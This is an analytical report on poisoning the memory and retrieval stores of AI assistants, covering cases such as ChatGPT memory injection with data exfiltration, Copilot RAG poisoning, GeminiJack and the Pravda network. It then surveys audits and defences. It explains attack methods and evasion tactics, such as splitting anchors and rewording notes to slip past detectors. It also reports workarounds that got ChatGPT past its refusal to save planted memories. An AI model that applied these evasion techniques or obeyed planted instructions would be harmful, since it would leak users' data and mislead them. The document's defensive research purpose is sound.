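Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced it. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes planting false memories through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a memory and used these memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could plant dozens at once, or delete all of the user's real ones.

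Planting a memory through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the planted text but at first refused to save anything, and the two workarounds Rehberger found worked only some of the time. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than treating the problem as a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then used the same weakness to steal data, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT's macOS app send the user's messages and its own replies to his server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. This continued in every later chat. OpenAI had partly blocked that kind of leak in December 2023, but only in the web version. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024, three months after Rehberger demonstrated the full attack. The fix closed the leak, but a web page or document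 could still plant a memory.

Rehberger didn't need an anchor, because ChatGPT loaded the saved memories into each new conversation. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file plants a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT carries it out before answering each question. Radware sells security products, as do several of the other companies that publish these demonstrations.

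Attacks on workplace assistants usually depend on retrieval. In Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*, a fictional employee wants a colleague to believe that Tamir Sharbat will be Microsoft's next chief executive. She writes a Word document containing the question she expects the colleague to ask, followed by a chatbot-written passage that supports the claim. PoisonedRAG combines the same two parts, but plants five texts instead of one.

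An employee shares a file with a colleague. Both accounts belong to the same organisation, so Microsoft 365 Copilot indexes the file even though he hasn't opened or accepted it. When he asks who the next chief executive is, Copilot names Sharbat. It also shows the source, so a careful reader could see that his colleague wrote the file. Zenity doesn't report a response from Microsoft.

The title of Zenity's post claims that one document is all an attacker needs. That was true for this question, but Microsoft hadn't named a next chief executive in the scenario, so the file had no real answer to compete with. If a user asked how much to pay a regular supplier, which Zenity suggests as a more harmful target, Copilot would probably also retrieve old invoices and contracts. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin also misled Copilot with planted documents. Their attack needs only basic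 access to the organisation's files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*.

GeminiJack, a flaw that the security company Noma found in Google's Gemini Enterprise, let an outsider plant hidden instructions by sending an employee an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The instructions took effect when the employee ran a routine search, and could have exposed emails, calendars and documents, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, and that Google has since patched it.

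Noma calls GeminiJack a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open anything. But the employee's search still has to return the planted item. An attacker who doesn't know what the employee will search for would therefore want a memory anchor.

These demonstrations show that an attack is possible in a product people use, but none gives a success rate. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed. Rehberger is unusually open about failures, reporting that one of his planted texts stopped working in July 2024 and that he had to find a way around whatever had changed.

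### An invented hot-dog champion

Anyone with a website can plant text in the store that a web-searching chatbot uses. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own site ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating his claims within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude didn't, but it may not have found the page yet.

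The chatbots almost certainly found Germain's page by searching, because a day is too short to train and release a new model. Gizmodo instead blames companies for feeding unvetted web text into their models. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, and no genuine page competed with Germain's.

The answers soon changed. Google's summary began to say that no prominent technology journalist is known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT offered a hypothetical ranking and, when Gizmodo questioned it further, described Germain's title as fake. Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they were already working on the problem, so a fix may explain the change. But new coverage alone could also explain it, because by then the web contained a BBC article and other posts explaining that the claim was false, and ChatGPT linked to some of them.

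Another of Germain's inventions, a list of traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, was less famous but lasted longer. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed a question about hula-hooping traffic police into Google, which returned Germain's fictional officers.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the hot-dog title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was because several other pages, including his own BBC article, had repeated his claim, even though they said it was false. If he is right, this is a real-world case of repetition helping a planted claim, but the evidence is one failed attempt and his guess about the reason.

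### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish propaganda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network has so few human readers, researchers suspect its real audience is AI systems.

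The American Sunlight Project named this tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers describe manipulating chatbots as the network's potential intent. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, are more certain of that intent. They cite a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The speech is evidence of an ambition, but it doesn't show that the plan worked.

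NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. The test shows that chatbots sometimes repeat claims the network has published, but they may have picked up those claims elsewhere. It therefore can't support Sadeghi and Blachez's claim that the network's 3.6 million articles are now part of what Western AI systems produce.

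Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far lower rates. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

They argue that the cause is data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. The number of answers citing Pravda, split by type of question, supports this:

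| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

This is crowding on the scale of the web, since a Pravda page sometimes gets cited when hardly any reliable pages answer a question, but not when many do. The average citation rate was 8%, but it varied widely between products. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave only 104 of the answers, so it must have cited Pravda in roughly three out of ten of its answers.

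The two teams tested different sets of chatbots with different questions, so the gap between 33.5% and 5% doesn't show that either was wrong. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, didn't publish its full question set or coding rules, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as repeating it. NewsGuard's results do include a separate category for debunked claims, but without the coding rules, outsiders can't check how it sorted answers that both repeated a claim and cast doubt on it.

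We can learn about a chatbot's live search from its citations, but not much about its training, because it could repeat a false claim it learned in training without citing anything. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, at least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't use a Pravda link to support the claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, although it apparently never cited Pravda. The chatbots could have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think the last is unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims, but they didn't test this.

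Stronger evidence on training came a year later, when *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. It also reported signs that language models have absorbed some of the content. The articles' presence in the archive doesn't by itself show that they affect models' answers, because developers filter the archive and it also contains a great deal of reliable reporting on the war. The finding that 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish doesn't show such an effect either, because the trigger phrase in that study had no competing text, while a false claim about Ukraine usually has plenty.

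People who plant false claims can also exploit data voids, where planting is easiest. Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors come from direct attempts to corrupt the systems, while others are an unintended effect of propagandists spreading false stories so widely that they turn up in search results. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their argument about the network's intentions is reasonable, but bulk publishing can fill a void by accident, so those intentions matter less to the person asking a chatbot a question.

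DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and in Wikipedia citations. A chatbot that relies on a Wikipedia article that cites the network could also repeat a claim without retrieving a Pravda page.

By November 2025, at least some of the tested questions had become harder to exploit. In an informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers. As with the hot dogs, the chatbots may have improved, or fact-checkers may simply have written about the claims by then.

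### When optimisation becomes manipulation

Much of what companies do to appear in AI answers is harmless. A hotel that puts its prices and refund rules on one clear page helps both the search program and the customer. Adding statistics and quotations, a method tested in the first experiment on generative engine optimisation, is also fine as long as they are real.

Lists in which a company ranks itself first are a more doubtful example. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list about 44% of the time when people asked for the best product of some kind. He didn't name the study, so the figure is hard to check. The practice is also older than chatbots, but visitors to the company's site can see who made the list and discount it, while someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may not realise that the top-ranked company wrote the ranking.

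Some companies go further and publish falsehoods. Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies have no side effects, and others that relied on a fake study of a medical product. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold retirement accounts drew on the companies' own press releases.

Google treats attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam, and it may lower an offending site's ranking or remove the site from results. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to May 15, 2026, and says it clarified existing rules without adding new ones.

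Several of those rules would apply to a memory anchor on a public web page. Keyword stuffing includes blocks of text that list every city a page is meant to rank for, much as InjecMEM's anchor lists health complaints. Google also bans sets of near-identical pages aimed at similar searches, which an attacker might use to cover a broad topic one subtopic at a time. Another rule covers mass-producing pages by rewording or translating other people's text to manipulate rankings.

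Under many of these rules, whether a page is acceptable depends on why somebody made it. A travel company might list 40 destinations because it flies to all of them, or because it wants to appear in searches about places it doesn't serve. Google looks at whether the page offers visitors anything useful, which is easier to judge than intent.

Google's rules don't cover an assistant's memory or a company's private documents, so they don't seem to apply to the "Summarize with AI" buttons. These buttons are manipulative because the visitor asked for a summary and didn't agree to save anything. Even if the company is a good source on its subject, the button plants a preference that the user never expressed.

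### Criminal use and harm

All 50 prompts Microsoft found came from real businesses, which fits the view that criminal use is still rare. But its researchers counted only prompts with a promotional purpose, so the total would have excluded any written to steal data. A criminal promoting a fake travel agency might also look like an ordinary business that markets aggressively.

Criminals may have easier options. Alyukov and colleagues point out that hostile groups routinely use AI to write phishing messages, translate text and adapt malware, and suggest that this may do more damage than manipulating chatbots. A phishing message can work the same day, while a planted record has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Criminal use of planted records is probably uncommon for that reason, but there is too little evidence so far to say how uncommon.

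The harm to users is even less clear. Hardly anyone would have asked which journalist was best at eating hot dogs, and the researchers in the Pravda tests wrote the questions themselves. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on what people ask, which would show how often users' questions fall into a data void.

The buttons' effect would be easier to measure. Microsoft has published a search that its security customers can run to list employees who clicked a suspicious link. With those employees' permission, a company could compare the list with the memories their assistants had saved. This would show how often a click saved a memory in real use, and asking each affected assistant for a recommendation would show whether the memory had changed the answer.

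## Auditing which records get retrieved

Someone who suspects a memory anchor usually doesn't know what it says or how it got into the store, and nobody can read every record in a large store. But an anchor is only useful to an attacker if it comes up for many questions, so an auditor can run a large set of questions through the search and look for records that come up unusually often.

### Counting appearances

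The auditor collects questions, runs each through the product's own search, and counts how often each record appears in the top k results. The search should include every step the product uses. Nie and colleagues showed that chunking and reranking change which planted text survives, so a count based on embeddings alone could flag records that never reach the prompt and miss others that do. If the product splits documents into chunks, the auditor should count each chunk separately.

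The count can give more weight to higher ranks. If each appearance is worth 1 divided by the rank, a record that comes first for 100 questions scores 100, and one that comes fifth for 100 questions scores 20. This weighting helps find records that dominate the rankings. But an anchor can reach the prompt from fifth place, so an auditor looking for anchors should also check the unweighted count.

The next step is to compare each record with a typical one. The mean and standard deviation are poor yardsticks, because a few hubs inflate both. Suppose five records have counts of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 1,000. The mean is 230 and the standard deviation is 385, so the last record is only two standard deviations above the mean. A robust z-score uses medians instead:

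z = (count − median count) / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their median. In this example the median is 40, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 960, and the MAD is 5. The last record now scores (1,000 − 40) / 5 = 192.

The formula stops working when more than half the records never appear, because the median and the MAD are then both 0. This is common in large stores. For example, 10,000 questions with k = 20 retrieve at most 200,000 different records, so at least 80% of the records in a store of a million never appear. The auditor can run more questions, or compare only the records that appeared at least once.

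Finally, the auditor reads the outliers, looks at the questions that returned them, and checks where each record came from. A high score only shows that a record comes up often, which can happen without anyone having planted it.

### A travel anchor among ordinary hubs

An audit that asks 10,000 questions of a store of 5,000 records and retrieves 20 records per question (k = 20) produces 200,000 hits, an average of 40 per record. If travel accounts for 5% of both the records and the questions, there are 250 travel records and 500 travel questions. An anchor retrieved for 60% of the travel questions and no others gets 300 hits.

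The system retrieves the anchor for only 3% of all questions, a rate that natural hubs can match. Habler and colleagues expect rates of 2% to 5% from normal documents. Among the 500 travel questions, though, the anchor's rate is 60%. If those questions return only travel records, the average travel record comes up for 40 of them, or 8%.

Narrowing the audit to travel removes competition from other records, but it doesn't make the anchor itself more extreme, because the anchor has 7.5 times the average number of hits in both counts. The table compares the anchor with a general help page that comes up for 6% of questions on every topic, assuming a median of 30 hits and a MAD of 15 in both scans (invented figures).

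| Record | Hits from all 10,000 questions | Robust z | Hits from 500 travel questions | Robust z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel anchor | 300 | 18 | 300 | 18 |
| General help page | 600 | 38 | 30 | 0 |

If the store has ten pages like this one and the auditor has time to read only ten records, the anchor won't be among them. It would probably rank first in a scan limited to travel questions.

### Cisco's Adversarial Hubness Detector

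The Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source scanner that Habler and colleagues at Cisco and Tel Aviv University published in February 2026, automates this audit. Its main score is the robust z-score of each record's hits, weighted by rank and closeness to the query. Three further checks adjust this score.

The cluster-spread check sorts the queries into groups by meaning and measures how evenly a record's hits fall across them:

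spread = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here n is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of the record's hits that came from group i. The result is 0 if all the hits came from one group and 1 if every group supplied the same share, so a record that comes up for every kind of question scores high. Hubs meant for all queries averaged 0.92 in the team's tests, but hubs aimed at one topic averaged 0.06, so this check does little to expose a memory anchor.

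The stability check adds a little random noise to the query embeddings and counts the hits again. Habler and colleagues treat a steady count as a sign of a hub, because a record in the middle of many queries should stay close to those queries when they shift slightly. Later, however, they credit the same check with catching hubs that lost up to 68% of their hits under stronger noise, even though the paper's formula would give those hubs a low score.

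The duplicate check looks for groups of identical or near-identical records, which an attacker might plant to cover more queries. It also gives large groups less weight, since these are often harmless boilerplate. An attacker who plants enough near-copies might benefit from this lower weight, though the paper doesn't test that.

To measure detection, the team planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Reviewing the 0.2% of items with the highest scores, which is ten items, found nine of the ten hubs. Reviewing 20 found all ten, along with ten harmless items. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs. (One figure caption claims 100% recall on the image collections from reviewing 0.1% of the items. That can't be right, because 0.1% is only five items and there were ten hubs to find.)

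Those hubs were meant to come up for every query. The team also built a harder test with ten planted hubs, each aimed at one topic, and 15 harmless hubs that came up for everything. A scan of all queries, with ten items reviewed, found none of the planted hubs, but a scan limited to queries on the targeted topic found all ten.

The 0% result comes partly from the test's design, because there were more harmless hubs than places on the review list. Even in the scan of all queries, a planted hub outscored a randomly chosen harmless item 99.5% of the time. In a store of 5,000 items, about 25 harmless ones would outscore the average planted hub, so an auditor who reviewed 50 items would probably have found most of the planted hubs.

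The 100% result assumes that the auditor knows which topic to scan. An auditor who doesn't know this has to scan every topic. With 20 topics and ten records to read in each, that means reading up to 200 records, or 4% of a store of 5,000. This is feasible, but it is up to 20 times the reading required for the 100% result.

### How far the evidence goes

The hub count becomes less reliable as planted records make up more of the store. The table shows how often a planted record outscored a harmless one, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

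| Planted share of the store | Average of five collections | Computer code | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

When so many records are planted, their retrieval counts shift the median and the MAD, so each one looks less unusual. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the same objection to anomaly checks on agent memories, since an attacker can plant similar entries until they become the norm. Habler and colleagues think planted records are unlikely to make up 10% or more of a collection. That is reasonable for a company's documents, but if an assistant has only 20 notes, two planted ones make up 10%.

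The team also scanned a million passages from MS MARCO with no planted hubs, to see how many false alarms the tool would raise. All of them scored below 10. Planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17, so the team suggests investigating anything above 10.

However, those planted hubs came from the other, much smaller collections. With 10,000 queries and k = 20, the average record gets 40 hits in a store of 5,000 but only 0.2 in a store of a million. The collections also cover different material, and some contain images. A score of 13 may therefore not mean the same thing in one store as in another. The MS MARCO scan gives an idea of how much reviewing is needed, but to test the threshold, the team would have to plant hubs among the million passages and scan again.

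The attackers in these tests also didn't try to avoid detection. The hubs seem to have been embeddings calculated directly rather than from text, which makes them more extreme than most attackers could produce with real sentences. Habler and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the scanner as future work.

An attacker could adapt by splitting the anchor. In the travel example, six narrower records, each covering a different 10% of questions, could replace the one that comes up for 60%. Each would get 50 hits and a robust z-score of (50 − 30) / 15 = 1.3, which wouldn't stand out even in a scan of travel questions. The duplicate check wouldn't help, since one record might be about refunds and another about visas. But the attacker would have to get six records saved instead of one, which is harder in an assistant's memory than in a shared document collection.

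### Choosing the audit questions

An audit can find an anchor only if its queries resemble the ones the anchor targets. Habler and colleagues' scanner can use real queries when they are available. In the tests, half the queries were embeddings of randomly chosen records and half were the centres of clusters of records.

Cluster centres are good probes for anchors, because a broad anchor lies near the middle of its topic. But they exaggerate how often people would retrieve it, since hardly anyone asks a question that sits exactly at the centre. Queries made from records could underestimate how often users retrieve an anchor built from sample questions, because documents and questions are embedded in slightly different places.

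Real questions from the product's logs avoid both problems, although they may contain private information and under-represent rare topics. If 0.1% of questions are about changing bank details, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them. With ten questions, an auditor would notice a record retrieved for nine of them but couldn't pick out one retrieved for only two. The auditor should therefore sample extra questions from topics where a false answer would be harmful, such as payments, medical advice and account security, and count how often each record is retrieved within each topic.

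If a topic has few logged questions, a language model can write more of them. Some should be vague, such as a request for general travel advice, because an anchor is most likely to rank highly for vague questions.

### False alarms and penalties

Many of the records an audit flags will be natural hubs. A help centre's page on how to contact support may come up for questions about refunds, lost luggage and passwords, and deleting it would make the product worse. Reviewing the questions that returned a record can help distinguish natural hubs from planted anchors. A contact page gives some help with most of the questions that return it, whereas an anchor may match questions about visas and earache remedies without answering either.

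Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, tested whether deleting the memories retrieved most often during attack tests would protect question-answering and shopping agents from MINJA, an attack that plants records by chatting with the agent. In the question-answering task, the attack's success rate fell only from 70% to 67% with GPT-4o, and rose from 50% to 52% with GPT-4o-mini. Deletion worked somewhat better for the shopping agent, where the success rate fell from 80–83% to 66–77%, depending on the model.

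These results apply more to MINJA than to anchors. In the question-answering task, the planted records targeted questions containing the word "food" and made up a fifth of the memory. The agent in this task compared questions by spelling instead of by embedding. Several planted records could support the same wrong answer, so removing one left others to take its place. The results still show that frequent retrieval is weak evidence against a record.

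A reranking penalty is a milder response than deletion. The system keeps the flagged record but subtracts something from its similarity score:

new score = similarity − penalty

With a penalty of 0.15, an anchor that scores 0.60 drops to 0.45, and genuine records that score 0.50 rank above it. A contact page that scores 0.80 for a question about contacting support would still rank well at 0.65. If a penalized record turns out to be harmless, the company can remove the penalty.

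The penalty works only if other records can take the anchor's place. An assistant with three travel notes and k = 5 will return a penalised travel note anyway, because the remaining candidates are about something else. A minimum score would keep it out, but the assistant would sometimes return fewer than five notes.

The penalty can also depend on a record's source. One defence in the *MemPoison* benchmark multiplies each record's relevance by a trust weight for the channel it came through. If web pages have a weight of 0.5, the score of a planted note from a web page falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The weight also halves the scores of accurate notes from the web, and it doesn't stop an attacker who plants text through a trusted channel.

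### Small memories and checks at each write

Counting hits works poorly in a personal memory. Suppose an assistant has 60 notes, three of them about travel, and k = 5. All three travel notes come up for nearly every travel question, so a planted one doesn't stand out, and the median of three counts is a poor baseline. Counting how often each note ranks first helps somewhat, because it is unusual for one note to rank first for most travel questions, even when there are only three. But a person can read 60 notes in a few minutes, so the simplest audit is to show the user every note and its source.

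The alternative is to check each note as the system saves it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) lists three such write-time defences, which scan the incoming content, admit only entries with verified provenance, or score each entry for anomalies. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, tested an anomaly score based on the user's recent questions:

score = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent question) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them)

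The system rejects a note whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for known-good notes. In a store of 1,000 synthetic memories, this raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of notes modelled on InjecMEM's broad anchors. Replacing about five words per note with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 20% to zero, with no loss in retrieval. An extended version that also compares spelling caught 60% of the original notes and 40% of the reworded ones.

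The formula may explain part of the low detection rate. Suppose 5% of recent questions are about travel, and a travel anchor has a similarity of 0.60 to each of those and 0.10 to everything else. Its average similarity is 0.125, so it scores 0.36. A genuine note that has a similarity of 0.80 to the one recent question it precisely answers, and is otherwise an average travel note, scores about 0.46, so the check would rate it as more suspicious than the anchor. Averaging over travel questions alone would reveal the anchor's advantage, for the same reason that a topic-scoped scan does.

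A second difficulty is that the check uses recent questions. If the user hasn't asked about travel lately, a travel anchor looks unrelated to those questions and passes the check, but it may still be retrieved when the user later asks about a cancelled flight. The developer could avoid this by using a fixed set of questions on important topics. Habler and colleagues propose a similar method as future work, in which the scanner would test each new record against a prepared set of queries.

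With a fixed set of questions, the system can compare the rankings before and after a write. Suppose the set has 40 travel questions and the memory holds enough notes that they compete for the top five places. A new note about one airline's baggage rules might enter the top five for six questions, while an anchor might do so for 30. The system could hold the anchor until the user approves it. The comparison should also list the records that dropped out. A planted record can do damage just by pushing out a correct one, so Sung and colleagues measured both the exposure of planted documents and the evidence that remained.

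Notes checked when they were first written need another check if the system later merges or rewords them, because the new wording has a new embedding. Replacing the embedding model changes every ranking, so the developer should repeat the full audit then.

Gowda also combined the anomaly score with other defences and reports that the combination caught every planted note without a false alarm. This result is probably due mostly to a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the defender adds to the wording of every legitimate note. The watermark also caught every planted note on its own. It depends on the defender controlling how notes enter the store. Gowda says that it fails silently when the assistant saves text automatically, which is how planted text usually gets into a memory.

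### Tests of the text itself

Other defences look for signs that someone has written a text to manipulate the ranking. The oldest of these checks perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's wording is according to a language model. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of documents from a large question-answering collection. Clean documents averaged 143. Documents with tokens optimised against the embedding model Contriever averaged 989, and those with tokens optimised against another embedding model, ANCE, averaged 5,726. A perplexity filter could therefore catch many of the manipulated documents.

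Fluent planted text scored lower than clean text. Documents with the user's question pasted in averaged 119, and documents that a specially trained language model had paraphrased to rank highly averaged 74. A filter strict enough to reject these would reject much of the genuine collection first. Even optimised tokens didn't always stand out, averaging 113 against a third embedding model, multilingual E5.

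RAGMask, one of the paper's two defences, tests whether a document's rank depends on a few words. It hides a short stretch of the document, recalculates the document's similarity to the question, and repeats this along the whole text. If hiding a stretch causes a large drop, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the document again. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that this reduced the success of all four attacks they tried, including the fluent ones. RAGMask would probably be less effective against a broad anchor, whose match with the topic is spread over dozens of terms. For example, hiding "earache" in a list of sixty complaints hardly changes the list's similarity to a question about coughs.

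*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests how stable each match between a question and a passage is. The method makes 20 slightly damaged versions of the match by dropping some of the passage's words and switching off parts of the embedding model at random. For each version, it calculates how the similarity score would respond to small changes in the embedding model. If the responses vary a lot between versions, the method lowers the passage's ranking score. The reasoning is that an optimised passage often depends on a few fragile features, which disappear in some versions and remain in others.

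ProGRank cut the attacks' success rate, as judged by a language model, from between 76% and 91%, depending on the collection, to zero. When the team let attackers tune their passages against ProGRank, the rate was still only 2% to 3%. But each question had only 50 clean passages competing with the planted ones, and all three attacks used optimised tokens. Yin and colleagues don't claim that every planted passage is unstable, and an anchor written in ordinary prose may well be stable.

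ProGRank was slower than GRADA, an earlier reranking defence that cut the attacks' success rate to between 3% and 8%. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, against 0.9 for GRADA. It also lowered answer quality on HotpotQA with no attack, from 0.44 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third defence, RAGuard, left attacks succeeding 31% to 39% of the time, but that comparison is a little unfair because *RAGuard* (2026) excludes from its scope attacks that optimise text with the retriever's gradients.

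An attacker can also split the attack across several records so that each looks unremarkable. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) studies such an attack and notes that the most effective planted documents may be easy to spot because of unnatural phrasing, heavy repetition or openly adversarial claims. Several plain documents, each contributing a small part, would avoid those signs, and each would also get fewer hits in a ranking audit.

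No test of the ranking can catch a plain false statement on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document saying that the capital of France is Berlin. It matches a question about France's capital as well as a correct document does. If it comes up only for that question, its hit count will look normal too.

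## Auditing which text sways the answer, and capping its influence

Planted text that passes every ranking test does harm only if it changes an answer. An auditor can look for that effect by measuring each retrieved record's salience, or influence on the answer. The three ways to do this are to read the model's attention, to remove records and ask again, and to start from a wrong answer and search for the text that caused it.

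### Attention

As a language model writes an answer, it weights every token in the prompt by how much that token should feed into the next word. These weights are called attention. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, add them up for each retrieved passage:

share of passage i = attention on passage i / attention on all retrieved passages

A long passage could get a high share just by having more tokens, so one version counts only the five or ten tokens in each passage that get the most attention.

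In one example, a model was asked how many of the six central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The right answer was five, but a planted passage gave three, and the model answered three. A few tokens in the planted passage, including the "3", each drew more attention than many of the genuine passages did in total.

Their Attention-Variance Filter calculates the variance of the passages' attention shares. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and recalculates. It stops when the variance is low enough, or when it has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted. The team set the threshold at 26.2, with shares in percentage points, by measuring clean searches. If nine of ten passages have equal shares, the filter removes the tenth once its share exceeds about 25%.

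The main tests planted one passage among ten from Google Search. On one set of news questions, a planted instruction made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time without the filter and between 1.6% and 5.0% with it. With the filter, attacks succeeded on average 5% to 7% of the time on each question set, but about 15% of the time when the passages came from Wikipedia. The filter also works for closed models such as GPT-4o, because a small open model can process the same text and supply the attention weights.

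In clean searches, the filter removed at least one passage 24% of the time. Accuracy fell by only 4% to 6% on average, because the remaining passages usually contained the answer too.

Choudhary and colleagues then tuned planted passages to spread the attention more evenly. These passages succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% in the worst case. Each rate comes from only 20 questions, chosen mostly because the original attack had already worked on them. The tuning took up to five hours per question on one high-end processor and required the model's weights and the exact genuine passages. A memory anchor would be harder to tune this way, because the attacker doesn't know the question or what else will be in the prompt.

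Planting more records is easier. At the same threshold, two planted passages among ten could each receive 20% of the attention without triggering the filter, and five could receive 75% in total. The method relies on planted passages being a minority.

Attention is also only a proxy. Choudhary and colleagues don't claim that it measures what caused the answer.

### Removing a record and asking again

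A removal test is more direct. The auditor takes one record out of the prompt, asks the question again and measures how much the probability of the suspicious answer drops.

Suppose a user's flight is cancelled and the prompt contains five records. One names the company's real travel agency, a planted one names the attacker's, and the others concern a passport, a seat and a hotel. The model recommends the attacker's agency with probability 0.70 (the figures here are invented). Removing the planted record lowers the probability to 0.02, a drop of 0.68, so the test easily identifies that record.

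The attacker then plants a reworded copy, which replaces the hotel note in the prompt and raises the probability to 0.80. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the probability falls only to 0.70.

| Record | Drop when removed, one planted record | Drop when removed, two planted records | Shapley value, two planted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agency | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Attacker's agency | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
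| Hotel note, then the reworded copy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Passport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seat preference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness of removal tests. Testing each record by itself would expose both copies, but it misses records that work only in combination. If one text says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie.

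The Shapley value, in the last column, handles both problems. It imagines adding the records to an empty prompt one at a time, and averages how much a record raises the probability over every possible order. In the example, a planted copy raises it by 0.88 if it comes before the other copy and the real agency's record, by 0.05 if it follows only the other copy, by 0.68 if it follows only the real agency's record, and by 0.10 if it follows both. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

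0.88 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 1/6 + 0.68 × 1/6 + 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.45

An exact calculation needs one prompt for every possible subset of the records, which is 32 prompts for five records and more than a million for 20, so in practice researchers estimate the value from a sample of orderings of the records.

If a record pushed a correct page out of the search results, removing the record from the prompt alone doesn't bring the page back. An auditor should therefore remove the record from the store and run the search again.

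Testing every record on every question would take a lot of computation. Testing only the records that a hub scan has flagged is more manageable. An anchor that comes up for 300 travel questions requires 600 answers, one with the record and one without it for each question. The auditor should compare what the answers recommend rather than their wording, which varies from run to run anyway.

CognitiveGuard, from Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, runs removal tests as a live defence. The attack it addresses plants subtly altered images in the memory of a shopping assistant. CognitiveGuard cleans each image when a user uploads it. Later, for each memory the assistant retrieves, it makes the assistant plan with and without that memory, and scores the difference:

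score = 1 − cos(plan with the memory, plan without it)

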